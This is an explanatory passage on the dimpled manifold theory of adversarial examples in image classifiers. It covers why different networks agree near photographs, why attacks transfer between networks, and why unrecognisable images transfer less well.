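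In the dimpled manifold model, different networks should have nearly the same boundary close to photographs but may differ widely elsewhere. According to the 2021 version, training typically reaches the same boundary whatever the starting weights, because a dimple for one group of images does not interfere with a dimple for another. The boundaries cannot match completely, since D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ordinary photographs.

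Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Thousands of directions are perpendicular to the photographs, and each network could place the "guacamole" side of a cat photograph in a different direction. An attack on one network would then rarely fool another, unless the data or a shared inductive bias led both to use similar directions. Non-robust features in the photographs could lead them to do so.

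Networks should differ more on inputs unlike any photograph, and some evidence suggests they do. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) discusses images that people cannot recognise but a network labels with high confidence. It reports that a related family of attacks transferred between architectures substantially less well than ordinary adversarial examples. A small perturbation of a photograph can exploit features that two networks have both learned from similar data, whereas a network's label for an unrecognisable image may depend on responses that the training photographs never constrained.
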